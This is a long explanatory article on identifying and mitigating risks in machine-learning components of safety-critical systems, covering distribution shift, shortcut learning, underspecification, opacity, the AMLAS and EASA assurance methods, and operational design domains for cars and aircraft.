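# Risk identification and mitigation for machine-learning systems: opacity, documentation and operational limits

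## How learning from data changes the risks of a system

In machine learning, people supply examples and a program derives a rule from them. Engineers use it when nobody can write the rule down, for instance to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image or to spot early eye disease in a photograph of the retina. Risk identification and mitigation is much older, and means working out how a system could hurt someone, then making that harm less likely or less severe. It developed around machinery and hand-written programs, and has worked very well in some areas, such as commercial aviation. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study of how the two fields fit together, puts the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being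 in a fatal accident.

Safety engineers have reduced risk largely by knowing in advance what each part of a system was supposed to do and checking that it did so. Both are harder when a component learns its behaviour from data, because of how developers build it.

### Training, testing and the missing specification

To build a pedestrian detector for a car, for example, developers begin with a large set of images, and people label each one according to whether it contains a pedestrian. The developers then choose a form for the model, usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At the start the parameters are arbitrary, and so are the outputs. The training program feeds in images, compares the outputs with the labels, and scores the mistakes with a formula called the loss function.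 It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the score, and repeats the process many thousands of times. When the score stops improving, the developers freeze the parameters, and the result is the trained model.

A model could score well on its training images by memorising them, so developers hold back some images for testing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual practice of splitting the available data at random into a training set and a test set. The random split makes the two sets alike except for the particular images they contain. The model's test error is the share of test images it gets wrong.

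In a safety-critical project with hand-written software, engineers first write requirements, for example that the brakes must engage when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. A programmer then writes code to meet each requirement. In a practice called requirements tracing, a reviewer can follow each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the test that exercises them, and back again. It is a defect if a requirement has no corresponding code or if code serves no requirement.

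A reviewer has no complete specification against which to check a learned component. According to the National Academies, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on the assumption that inputs between the examples call for outputs between the labels. Engineers would probably struggle to write a better specification by hand. They turned to learning because "there is a car in this image" has no obvious translation into conditions on pixel values.

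Developers still choose the network's form, the data, the loss function and the procedure for adjusting the parameters. These design decisions determine how the model learns but not what it learns, which developers discover afterwards, mostly by testing.

### Hazard, risk and failure

In safety engineering, harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition in which a system can cause harm, such as when a moving car's detector has not registered the person ahead. Risk combines the probability that a hazard leads to harm with the severity of that harm, so a very rare reactor meltdown and a fairly common car crash can both deserve attention. Every system carries some risk, so the National Academies count a system as safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates for that use. This level differs even between a commercial aircraft and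 the same aircraft in military service.

A failure occurs when a system, or part of one, does not do what its users require. Failures and hazards do not always occur together. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian while the car is parked has failed without creating a hazard.

Engineers divide failures into random and systematic ones. A random failure happens when a part wears out or breaks, such as a relay that sticks. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but testing many relays gives a failure rate, and fitting a spare helps because two relays seldom stick at once. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design. Every copy contains the mistake and fails under the same conditions, so an identical spare does not help. To guard against systematic failures, engineers rely on precise requirements, independent review and tests of each requirement.

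When a detector misses a pedestrian, the failure is systematic under this division, because nothing has worn out and every copy of the detector will normally give the same wrong answer for the same image. The usual remedies are hard to apply, however, because the programmer did not misread a requirement and no particular line of code is wrong. Developers know the fault only as a rate of misses per image, which is also how they know random failures. But the misses cluster in conditions that the training data covered badly, whereas relays break independently of one another. The National Academies conclude that the established safeguards against systematic software failure are not generally compatible with components that do not start from a specification.

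The rates are also high by the standards of the older discipline. The National Academies describe a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, as excellent, whereas the software standard they cite is meant to enable failure rates below one in a billion in critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because an error on one photograph differs from a failure in an hour of operation, and a car has many successive frames in which to detect the same pedestrian. Adjusting for these differences would still leave a large gap, and the National Academies think statistical learning alone will not close it.

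### What a test measures

A little notation makes it clear what a test error does and does not support. Suppose that images arrive from some source, and let P, the data distribution, stand for how often the source yields each combination of an image X and its correct label Y. Write f(X) for the model's output and ℓ for the loss, the penalty for a mistake. The expected error of the model under P is

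R(f, P) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], for pairs (X, Y) that come from P,

where E means the average over everything the source could produce, with common cases counting for more than rare ones. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f, P) is just the probability that the model gets the next image from P wrong.

A test set drawn at random from P gives an estimate of R(f, P), and a larger test set gives a better one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, liken the result to a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P. The contract does not cover performance on other distributions or on any single image.

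Suppose a detector errs on 1% of day images and 40% of night images. Its developers test it on 10,000 images, of which 2% show night scenes. The expected result is about 98 errors on the 9,800 day images and 80 on the 200 night images, for an error rate of 1.78%, with a statistical uncertainty of roughly a quarter of a percentage point either way. If a customer then uses the detector where 30% of the images show night scenes, the expected error rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 40%, or 12.7%, even though the detector's parameters have not changed. The test accurately measured the error rate for its own mixture of images, and ten times as many images from that mixture would only have made the 1.78% estimate more precise.

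This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes. The training data may cover some of the intended conditions poorly. Developers may have built the data in a simulator that differs from the real world, often because the dangerous cases are too rare to film. Cases that were rare in training may also become common in use, as in the example. The National Academies add that this last problem often occurs when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is used at one that treats mainly veterans or rural patients.

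The example also shows why training tends to produce such detectors. Suppose the developers had a second candidate that was wrong on 2% of day images and 5% of night images.

| | Day error | Night error | Error with 2% night images | Error with 30% night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 1% | 40% | 1.78% | 12.7% |
| Second detector | 2% | 5% | 2.06% | 2.9% |

Selecting the detector with the lower test error means selecting the first one. Training leads to the same trade-off because it also minimises an average in which night images carry little weight. Reporting day and night errors separately would have exposed the problem here, but somebody would have had to think of night as a separate case, and the 200 night images would have estimated the night error only to within about seven percentage points either way.

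### Shortcuts, underspecification and entanglement

The feature that determines a model's output is often one that nobody thought to check. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape. At least three rules would have passed the original test, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), so no number of additional test pictures with the same arrangement could have shown which rule the network had learned.

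Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It works on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In one case they describe, a classifier detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Such a model could score well on tests while having learned little about pneumonia.

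Developers can try to reduce a model's reliance on a known shortcut by training it on examples where the shortcut fails, but this can lower accuracy on ordinary data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers retrained two fairly small models that handle images and text together, adding more and more kinds of misleading association to the training data. Accuracy rose on images with kinds of misleading association absent from the retraining but fell on ordinary images, evidently because the shortcuts had helped the models there. Examples that break a shortcut are also inherently scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several correction methods in a setting where, for all but one dataset, the groups that broke the association had only two examples each, few enough for a model to get right by luck. The scores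 researchers used to choose between corrected models were well above the final test scores and, on the harder datasets, sometimes led them to choose the wrong settings.

D'Amour and colleagues found that the training data is only partly to blame for these problems. If cows in the training photographs always stand on grass, a model may learn to rely on the grass, but not every model trained on those photographs necessarily will. A training procedure is called underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good test scores. Which one the developers get then depends on choices that nobody meant to matter.

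One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model in which each infected person passes the disease to β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the case counts. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is ill at once in the first epidemic and under 5% in the second. A program that fits the early data will arrive at one pair or another depending on where its search began.

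Neural networks have millions of parameters, whereas this model has two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, identical except for the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the random choices made in training. On the ordinary test, all 50 were right about 75.9% of the time, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times larger. A copy's rank on the ordinary test did little to predict its rank on the altered images. The standard deviation varied considerably with the type of alteration, and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness.

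The same researchers repeated the exercise with ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They tested the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, which is a realistic unfamiliar condition. The copies differed more on these images than on the standard test. Two copies whose stated probabilities were about equally trustworthy on the four familiar cameras behaved quite differently on the fifth. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 287 images came from the new camera, but chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). Safety evidence therefore applies only to the particular trained model that was tested. Retraining with the same data and code produces a new component, whose behaviour outside the old test conditions is again unknown.

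Entanglement is a risk that arises when someone changes a working system. Ordinary software has firm boundaries between its parts so that engineers can change one without affecting the others. A learned model mixes all its inputs together, so a change in the values of one input can alter how the model uses every other input. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extends it to training settings and data selection. The paper presents observations from Google engineers with long experience of running such systems, rather than experiments like those of D'Amour and colleagues.

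Correcting a fault in one part of a machine-learning system can make the system's outputs worse. Suppose a model was trained on data from a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. If the team responsible for the thermometer corrects it without telling anyone, the model's outputs immediately go wrong because the model was fitted to the false readings. A similar problem can occur in a system that combines several models. Combining them works because they make different mistakes, so improving one model can lower the accuracy of the whole system if its remaining mistakes overlap more with those of the others. Engineers limit the work of changing ordinary software by re-testing only the part they changed, but they cannot safely do so with these systems.

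### Three sources of opacity

All of this would matter less if people could read a trained model as they read code. A reviewer who saw that the pneumonia classifier depended on a metal token would reject it without testing it. A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot tell why it gives the outputs it does. In her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity, which call for different remedies.

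Some systems are opaque because a company or public body keeps them hidden, to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming them. The remedy is disclosure, if necessary only to an auditor who keeps the details confidential. Another source of opacity is lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. Education helps, as does access to specialists who can read the code for them.

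The remaining source of opacity is the scale and form of the learned function, which neither disclosure nor technical training removes. An expert who can see every parameter still faces millions of numbers. Burrell's example was a network that reads handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two loops, one above the other, but the network does not divide the task into steps of that kind, and its intermediate results match nothing a person would name. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that developers may retrain a system within weeks, before anyone could finish reviewing the previous version. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice. That may be too strong for a model whose parameters stay fixed, since people can inspect every step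 of its arithmetic, even though they cannot explain what the steps mean.

Developers can only partly remedy this kind of opacity. They can choose a simpler model where one is adequate. They can study the opaque model with interpretability tools, although *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting misleading associations as still a significant challenge. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates a network's internal signals into features that people can try to label. It has shown promise where the misleading feature is simple, but has often found nothing when the data differed from the training data. Developers can also test the model's behaviour without examining its internals, which again raises the question of what the tests cover.

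### Where five approaches would begin

The literature contains five positions on how to manage these risks, and most practitioners hold some mixture of them. People who would extend safety engineering begin by analysing the hazards, then ask what evidence about data and training could replace the trace from requirement to code, which a learned system lacks. A second group would first write down the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which the system is designed to work properly, and then keep the system inside it. Advocates of understandable models would first try a model simple enough for a person to follow, and would want a reason before accepting a more opaque one. A fourth group would start by documenting where the data came from and what the model is for, using a datasheet and a model card. The last group would judge a system by its measured performance, and would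 start by testing it on cases from the place where people will use it.

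## The case for extending safety engineering to learned components

Proponents of extending safety engineering to learned components start with the whole system and then turn to the model. A detector's parameters can cause harm only through what the system does, such as a car failing to brake, and engineers can study how that might happen without reading the parameters. Once they know how the detector could contribute to the failure, they can set requirements for it and collect evidence that it meets them, as they would for a brake. On this view, the missing specification changes the kind of evidence but not the logic. Reviewers trace each requirement to properties of the training data and to test results instead of to lines of code.

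The most detailed method of this kind is AMLAS, from a safety research group at the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process that runs alongside development and ends in a written argument for safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a counterpart for aircraft, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published one for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. The National Academies share the aim but are more reserved, and present combining machine learning and safety engineering as a research agenda.

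Ordinary software offers a precedent for extending safety engineering to learned components. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out that software once spread through safety-related systems as quickly as machine learning is spreading now, and that engineers responded by writing explicit arguments for safety. They concede that the methods developed for software do not apply to learned components, and propose new activities for each stage of development.

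### Finding hazards before opening the model

Engineers usually look for hazards with one of three techniques, or a mixture. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the system's components, the ways each could fail, and the effect each failure would have on the whole system. For a pedestrian detector, the failures would include missing a person, reporting a person in the wrong place, and reporting a person where there is none. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

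The effects of an error depend on the road. Paterson and colleagues describe a car on a motorway that recognises a sign but misjudges the sign's location. The sign applies only to traffic leaving at the junction, but the car stops abruptly on the main carriageway. An engineer who uses failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) assumes that the system divides into parts, that somebody can list how each part fails, and that examining failures one at a time will normally reveal enough.

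To build a fault tree, engineers start with an accident, work backward to the events that could cause it, and join those events with "and" and "or". Suppose a car has two cameras, each with its own detector, and overlooks a pedestrian only if both detectors do. If each detector misses one pedestrian in 100 and the misses are independent, the car overlooks one in 10,000. But suppose 2% of pedestrians appear in heavy rain, where each detector misses 30%, and each misses only 0.4% of the rest. Each detector still misses about one in 100 overall, but the car now overlooks about 18 in 10,000, even if the misses are independent within each condition. It is easy to wrongly assume overall independence with learned components, because two detectors trained on similar data will probably perform poorly in the same conditions.

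Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines how a system is controlled. Engineers diagram the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, such as "brake", they then ask when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, mistime it, or apply it for too long or too short a time. This analysis can reveal possible accidents in which no part breaks. In the vehicle that Paterson and colleagues describe, detections go into an object database with limited capacity, so the software has to merge and discard entries. If it discards the entry for a pedestrian whom the detector correctly found, the car will not brake, even though every component worked as designed.

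STPA suits learned systems rather well, though it requires engineers to know the control structure. It identifies dangerous scenarios, such as a late detection, but doesn't estimate how often they will occur.

### Following one detector through AMLAS

AMLAS starts once such an analysis is complete. In its six stages, engineers define what the learned component is responsible for, turn that into requirements on the model, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and deploy it in the system. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the early stages with a pedestrian detector in a car approaching a crossing. The table traces this example down from the hazard, using their figures.

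| Level | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Vehicle hazard | The car nears a crossing without having registered a person there |
| Component requirement | At 50 metres from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position |
| Model performance requirements | No bounding box more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person; position within 5 pixels; presence of a person identified with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
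| Model robustness requirements | The same performance across the expected range of lighting, and whatever the person's pose |
| Data requirements | Images from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting; camera position representative of the real vehicle |
| Verification evidence | Results for each requirement on images that developers did not use to build the model |

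The component requirement does not mention machine learning, so engineers could give it to a team that planned to use radar. If a separate radar shares the job, they can require less of the camera. They also have to account for any human backup, including a driver's tendency to trust the machine too much.

The next step is hard because "correct position" is not defined in terms of the boxes a network outputs. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to write down a "semantic gap", and accept that a complete set of requirements is very hard to formalise for an open road. They suggest that experts review the requirements, or that engineers simulate a car whose detector meets them exactly and see whether the car is safe. The simulation can expose a bad requirement before anybody has trained a model.

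The figure of 0.93 shows why such a check matters. A car at 50 km/h covers the 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, enough time for a camera running at ten frames a second to take 36 frames. These frames show the same person in the same dark coat, so a detector that misses one will probably miss the next. If misses were independent, a detector that missed the person in 7% of frames would miss five given frames in a row fewer than twice in a million. Since they probably are not, a detector could meet the 0.93 requirement and still overlook certain people for the whole approach. A limit on consecutive misses would address the hazard more directly.

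The kind of error also matters. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than misreading it as 70, although an accuracy score counts each as one mistake.

Data requirements now serve much of the purpose that code review used to serve. Engineers using AMLAS write requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The labels must be accurate too. If two labellers disagree about where a half-hidden pedestrian stands, no model can reliably locate the pedestrian to within 5 pixels, so an example rule in the guidance defines the position as the person's extremity closest to the roadway. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model's errors fell by 30% in relative terms after three retinal specialists settled their labels by discussion instead of majority vote. Their example of poor balance is a DeepMind model for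 acute kidney failure whose training data was 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for women too.

The developers then train candidate models and compare them on an internal test set, keeping a separate set for verification. If the chosen detector were right on 95% of 1,000 independent verification images, engineers could be 95% confident that its true accuracy exceeded 93%. The same score on 200 images would not support that conclusion. The robustness requirements multiply the number of images needed, since each of the four lighting conditions and each unusual pose needs enough of its own. Deployment comes last because some requirements, such as how quickly the detector responds, depend on the car's hardware as well as the model.

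Engineers combine all of this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In the AMLAS version, the top claim is that the detector satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Claims about development and deployment support it. The development branch divides into claims that the model requirements properly express the component requirement and that the model meets them. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test result. The argument also includes an explicit assumption that the hazard analysis gave the component the right requirements.

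A reviewer who doubts the 0.93 figure therefore knows which claim to question and what depends on it, which is an advantage over test reports alone. Paterson and colleagues warn that inappropriately reusing an argument from another safety case could be dangerous, and they offer explicit argument patterns to reduce that risk. A well-organised argument can still have a gap in its evidence. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the loose specification that makes machine learning attractive is a significant problem for rare events, which include most accidents.

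For road vehicles, older safety standards already cover some failures of learned components. ISO 26262 deals with electrical and electronic malfunctions, and ISO 21448 with hazards that arise when a function works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. A pedestrian detector that misses someone in a dark coat usually falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on both standards for components that use AI, so carmakers can keep their existing process and add to it. It gives guidance on deriving requirements, managing data, verifying the model, monitoring it in operation and arguing that it is safe.

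### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have a harder problem, because their rules depend heavily on tracing requirements and measuring how thoroughly tests exercise the code, usually by the share of it they run (structural coverage). Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure fails for neural networks. Every input passes through all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

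EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which it defines in its March 2024 concept paper as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new data, and be robust.

The traditional development process has the shape of a V. Engineers go down one side from aircraft requirements to code and up the other through tests that match each level. EASA extends the V to a W for learned components. Developers go down from requirements through data management to training, then up to verification of the trained model. They go down again to convert the model into a form that runs on aircraft hardware, then up through verification and integration of the converted version. The second pass is necessary because conversion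 can change the model's behaviour, for example when engineers reduce the precision of its parameters to save memory.

EASA requires datasets to be both complete and representative. A dataset is complete if it covers the conditions in the operational design domain, and representative if it contains them in the right proportions. The test set with 2% night images in the earlier example could have been representative of the roads it came from and still had too few night images to be complete. To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing each operating parameter, such as altitude or time of day, into bands and counting the examples in every combination. Five parameters with ten bands each produce 100,000 combinations, and ten parameters produce ten billion. It is also impossible to list every background that might appear in an image. EASA accepts that judging completeness usually requires extensive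 expert work, case by case.

For generalisation, EASA asks applicants for a number. Let G be the gap between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. The applicant should show that G is smaller than some tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Statistical learning theory offers a way to calculate ε. EASA's version is

G < √( (d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n ),

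where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. With δ at 5%, a simple family with d = 10 and 100,000 examples has a guaranteed gap below about 3 percentage points. For a family with d = 1,000,000 and ten million examples, the guarantee is only that the gap is below 55 points, which is useless. Even a billion examples would leave about 9. EASA recognises that bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to help.

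The alternative is to use a test set to calculate a bound that does not depend on the model's size. By a standard inequality, 10,000 independent test images give 95% confidence that the true error is no more than about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. This result is usable, but both calculations assume that the images in operation come from the same source as the images in the data. The bound therefore covers sampling error but not distribution shift, and its usefulness depends on the experts' earlier judgement of how representative the data are.

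EASA addresses other conditions through stability and robustness. Applicants must examine how changing some of the data or the random starting point affects training, which would expose the kind of variation D'Amour and colleagues found among their 50 classifiers. They must also check that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the trained model anywhere in its operating domain. Tests must cover adverse weather, inputs unlike the training data and inputs designed to fool the model. Mathematical proofs of robustness may help, though EASA notes that they currently seem to work only near particular inputs.

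EASA expects that developers will not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough, and it plans separate measures for the remaining risk. It also restricts where the method applies. Aviation engineers grade items by how severe a failure could be, starting at level A, where it could be catastrophic, and EASA will initially refuse learned items at levels A and B. This is probably the most important qualification to the case for extending safety engineering, because it means EASA does not yet trust the method with the functions on which the low fatality rate of commercial jets most depends.

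There is some evidence that safety engineering can be extended to learned components at lower assurance levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The company gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) details of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed how such evidence could satisfy existing rules. The company chose this function partly because little could go wrong, since it is at level D and the pilot makes the decision.

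The FAA also has doubts about the European emphasis on process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants applicants to measure properties of the finished model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. This concern seems well founded because a team could follow every step of the W carefully and still produce a poor detector. However, EASA does require tests of the final model, so the disagreement is largely about how much weight to give a good process.

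### Rules still in preparation

None of this is yet settled law. EASA has applied its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which set requirements for a single product. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal for general rules, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

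On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. EASA invited comments on this extension until 12 August. The proposed issue also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

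The industry standard that would tell applicants how to comply is late. A joint committee of EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States has been working on it since 2019; EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December and supporting material to follow by mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA had worried that the standard might not be ready in time for its rulemaking, and that the first edition covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for anything more critical.

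### Khlaaf's objection and Torc's reply

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf questions borrowing hazard methods for AI, objecting that failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) suits random component failures and misses systematic ones. For an entry such as "relay sticks", an engineer can estimate the likelihood from test data and add a spare relay. If the engineer treats "detector misses pedestrian" the same way, the table looks complete but does not show when or why the detector fails.

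This is a strong objection to any FMEA that treats a trained model as one more part, but a weaker one to the wider programme. STPA can find accidents in which no part fails, and engineers using AMLAS spend most of their effort on requirements, data and verification, where systematic faults arise. They still need the hazard analysis to identify which of the model's outputs are dangerous, so any omissions in it would carry over into their work.

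Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, applies FMEA to each step of the pipeline that produces the model, instead of to the model alone. Manufacturers have long analysed the steps of a production line in a similar way. For the pedestrian detector, an entry under labelling might be that labellers skip people who are half hidden behind parked cars. The detector would then learn to ignore them, and the remedy might be a written rule and a second labeller for a sample of images. Such a fault is systematic, so Khlaaf's objection applies more to what engineers usually analyse with FMEA than to the technique itself.

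The reply works best for mistakes that can be traced to a specific step. A team that examined data collection carefully could well have noticed that its chest X-rays carried a token identifying the hospital. It could also have recorded the risk that an upstream team would recalibrate a thermometer without warning. In both cases, the analysis would lead to a specific check at a point where the mistake is easy to correct.

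Torc's method works less well when every step goes as planned, as it did for the 50 classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained. An engineer could list "training returns an arbitrary choice among equally good models" as a failure and respond by testing several copies in unfamiliar conditions, but somebody must still decide which conditions to test. An engineer who examines one step at a time can also miss interactions between steps. For example, a better labelling rule may change which shortcuts are useful to the model during training. The likelihood scores are another weakness, because teams seldom have failure records for labelling or training comparable to those for relays, and must rely on judgement. The method is a good way to organise what a team already suspects about its pipeline, but it gives much weaker grounds for believing that the list of failures is complete.

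## The case for restricting a system to defined operating conditions

A team can control where people use a detector even if it cannot list every way the detector might fail. Nobody can specify a learned component's behaviour for every input, so supporters of operating limits would specify the conditions in which tests have shown it to be adequate, and use the system only in those conditions.

The detector that was wrong on 1% of day images and 40% of night images had an expected error of 12.7% for the customer with 30% night images. If that customer switches it off at night, the error falls to 1%, without retraining and without anyone learning why the detector fails in the dark. The original test already provides the evidence for this figure, because its 9,800 day images are enough to estimate the day error to within about 0.2 percentage points. The alternative detector did far better at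 night but was wrong on 2% of day images, so it would be the worse choice for daytime use.

A limit also makes test results less sensitive to the mix of conditions. Suppose engineers divide the permitted conditions into k bands, such as dry daylight and wet daylight, and tests show that the error Rⱼ in each band is at most e. If a share wⱼ of the inputs comes from band j, the expected error in use is

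w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ ≤ e,

whatever the shares are. A wetter year than usual cannot push the error above e while the system stays within the bands. The bound can fail if a band contains a mixture of its own, such as drizzle and cloudbursts, so engineers have to choose the bands with care.

The argument is strongest when conventional components enforce the limit. A program that reads a clock and switches off a detector at dusk has a complete specification, so engineers can trace and test it by established methods. They still cannot interpret the detector's model, but it only has to perform well under the conditions in which they have tested it.

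### From driving to aviation

The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from automated driving. SAE International's J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses it for the conditions in which a driving feature should function, including limits on place, surroundings and time of day. The UK's national standards body, BSI (2020), published PAS 1883 as the first taxonomy for specifying such a domain. Such a taxonomy might divide weather into types, and rainfall into rates in millimetres per hour. PAS 1883 informed an international standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, *Road Vehicles*, 2023), and BSI has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to that standard, *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025). These standards help carmakers and regulators describe limits in the same terms, but a carmaker still has to find out what its system's limits are,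 such as how much rain its detector can handle.

Aviation has long had operating limits under other names. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work properly. Flying outside the envelope is usually dangerous.

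EASA adapted SAE's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) and distinguished the operational domain, which covers the whole AI-based system, from the ODD, which covers the learned component inside it. The ODD needs more detail because a camera-based model may depend on brightness, contrast or blur from vibration, which would not be listed for the aircraft as a whole. Its ranges are often narrower, since developers may confine the component to the part of the operational domain where it meets its requirements. In exceptional cases, a few ranges may be wider if that improves the model's performance.

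Kaakai and colleagues illustrate these levels with the operating envelope of a hypothetical learned component. It works only during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data from take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the designers restrict the model to sea level and above, and another part of the component must handle airports below sea level. The example also includes a mistake in the speed limit. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the designers must either exclude them or discover in service that the limit should have been higher, perhaps Mach 0.5.

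EASA also expects applicants to choose data sources that fit the ODD, which should state how often values occur as well as their range. The available data can in turn limit the ODD, as in the take-off example, where a shortage of data narrowed the model's domain. EASA expects several rounds of adjustment, which might end once the model reaches its required performance. This is reasonable, although a team could also reach that point by repeatedly removing the conditions in which its model does badly. Reviewers should ask which other part of the system, or which person, becomes responsible for each condition removed.

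### Ranges, dependencies and ways to record them

An ODD includes a list of parameters and their ranges, as well as the dependencies between parameters, because the limits on one often depend on the value of another. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the list the taxonomy and the dependencies the ontology. They give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on the weather and visibility. The ranges are often fairly obvious, but some dependencies are almost impossible to define in advance.

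Suppose a car's detector is adequate at up to 100 km/h on a dry road, and its safe speed falls by 5 km/h for each millimetre of rain per hour, up to 10 millimetres. A plain table would give two ranges, 0 to 100 km/h and 0 to 10 mm/h. It would therefore permit 100 km/h in the heaviest rain, when the safe limit is 50 km/h. A quarter of the combinations within the table's ranges are outside the safe operating domain.

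Tables are easy to read and review, and structured file formats such as OpenODD, from the automotive standards association ASAM, let programs read them too. To include the dependency on rain, engineers can add the inequality

speed ≤ 100 − 5 × rainfall.

A region bounded by linear inequalities like this one is a convex polytope. Checking whether a condition lies inside takes a few multiplications, and an expert can question each inequality separately. But the sides are flat, and many real limits are curved. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, for example, so a limit that ties speed to visibility will be curved.

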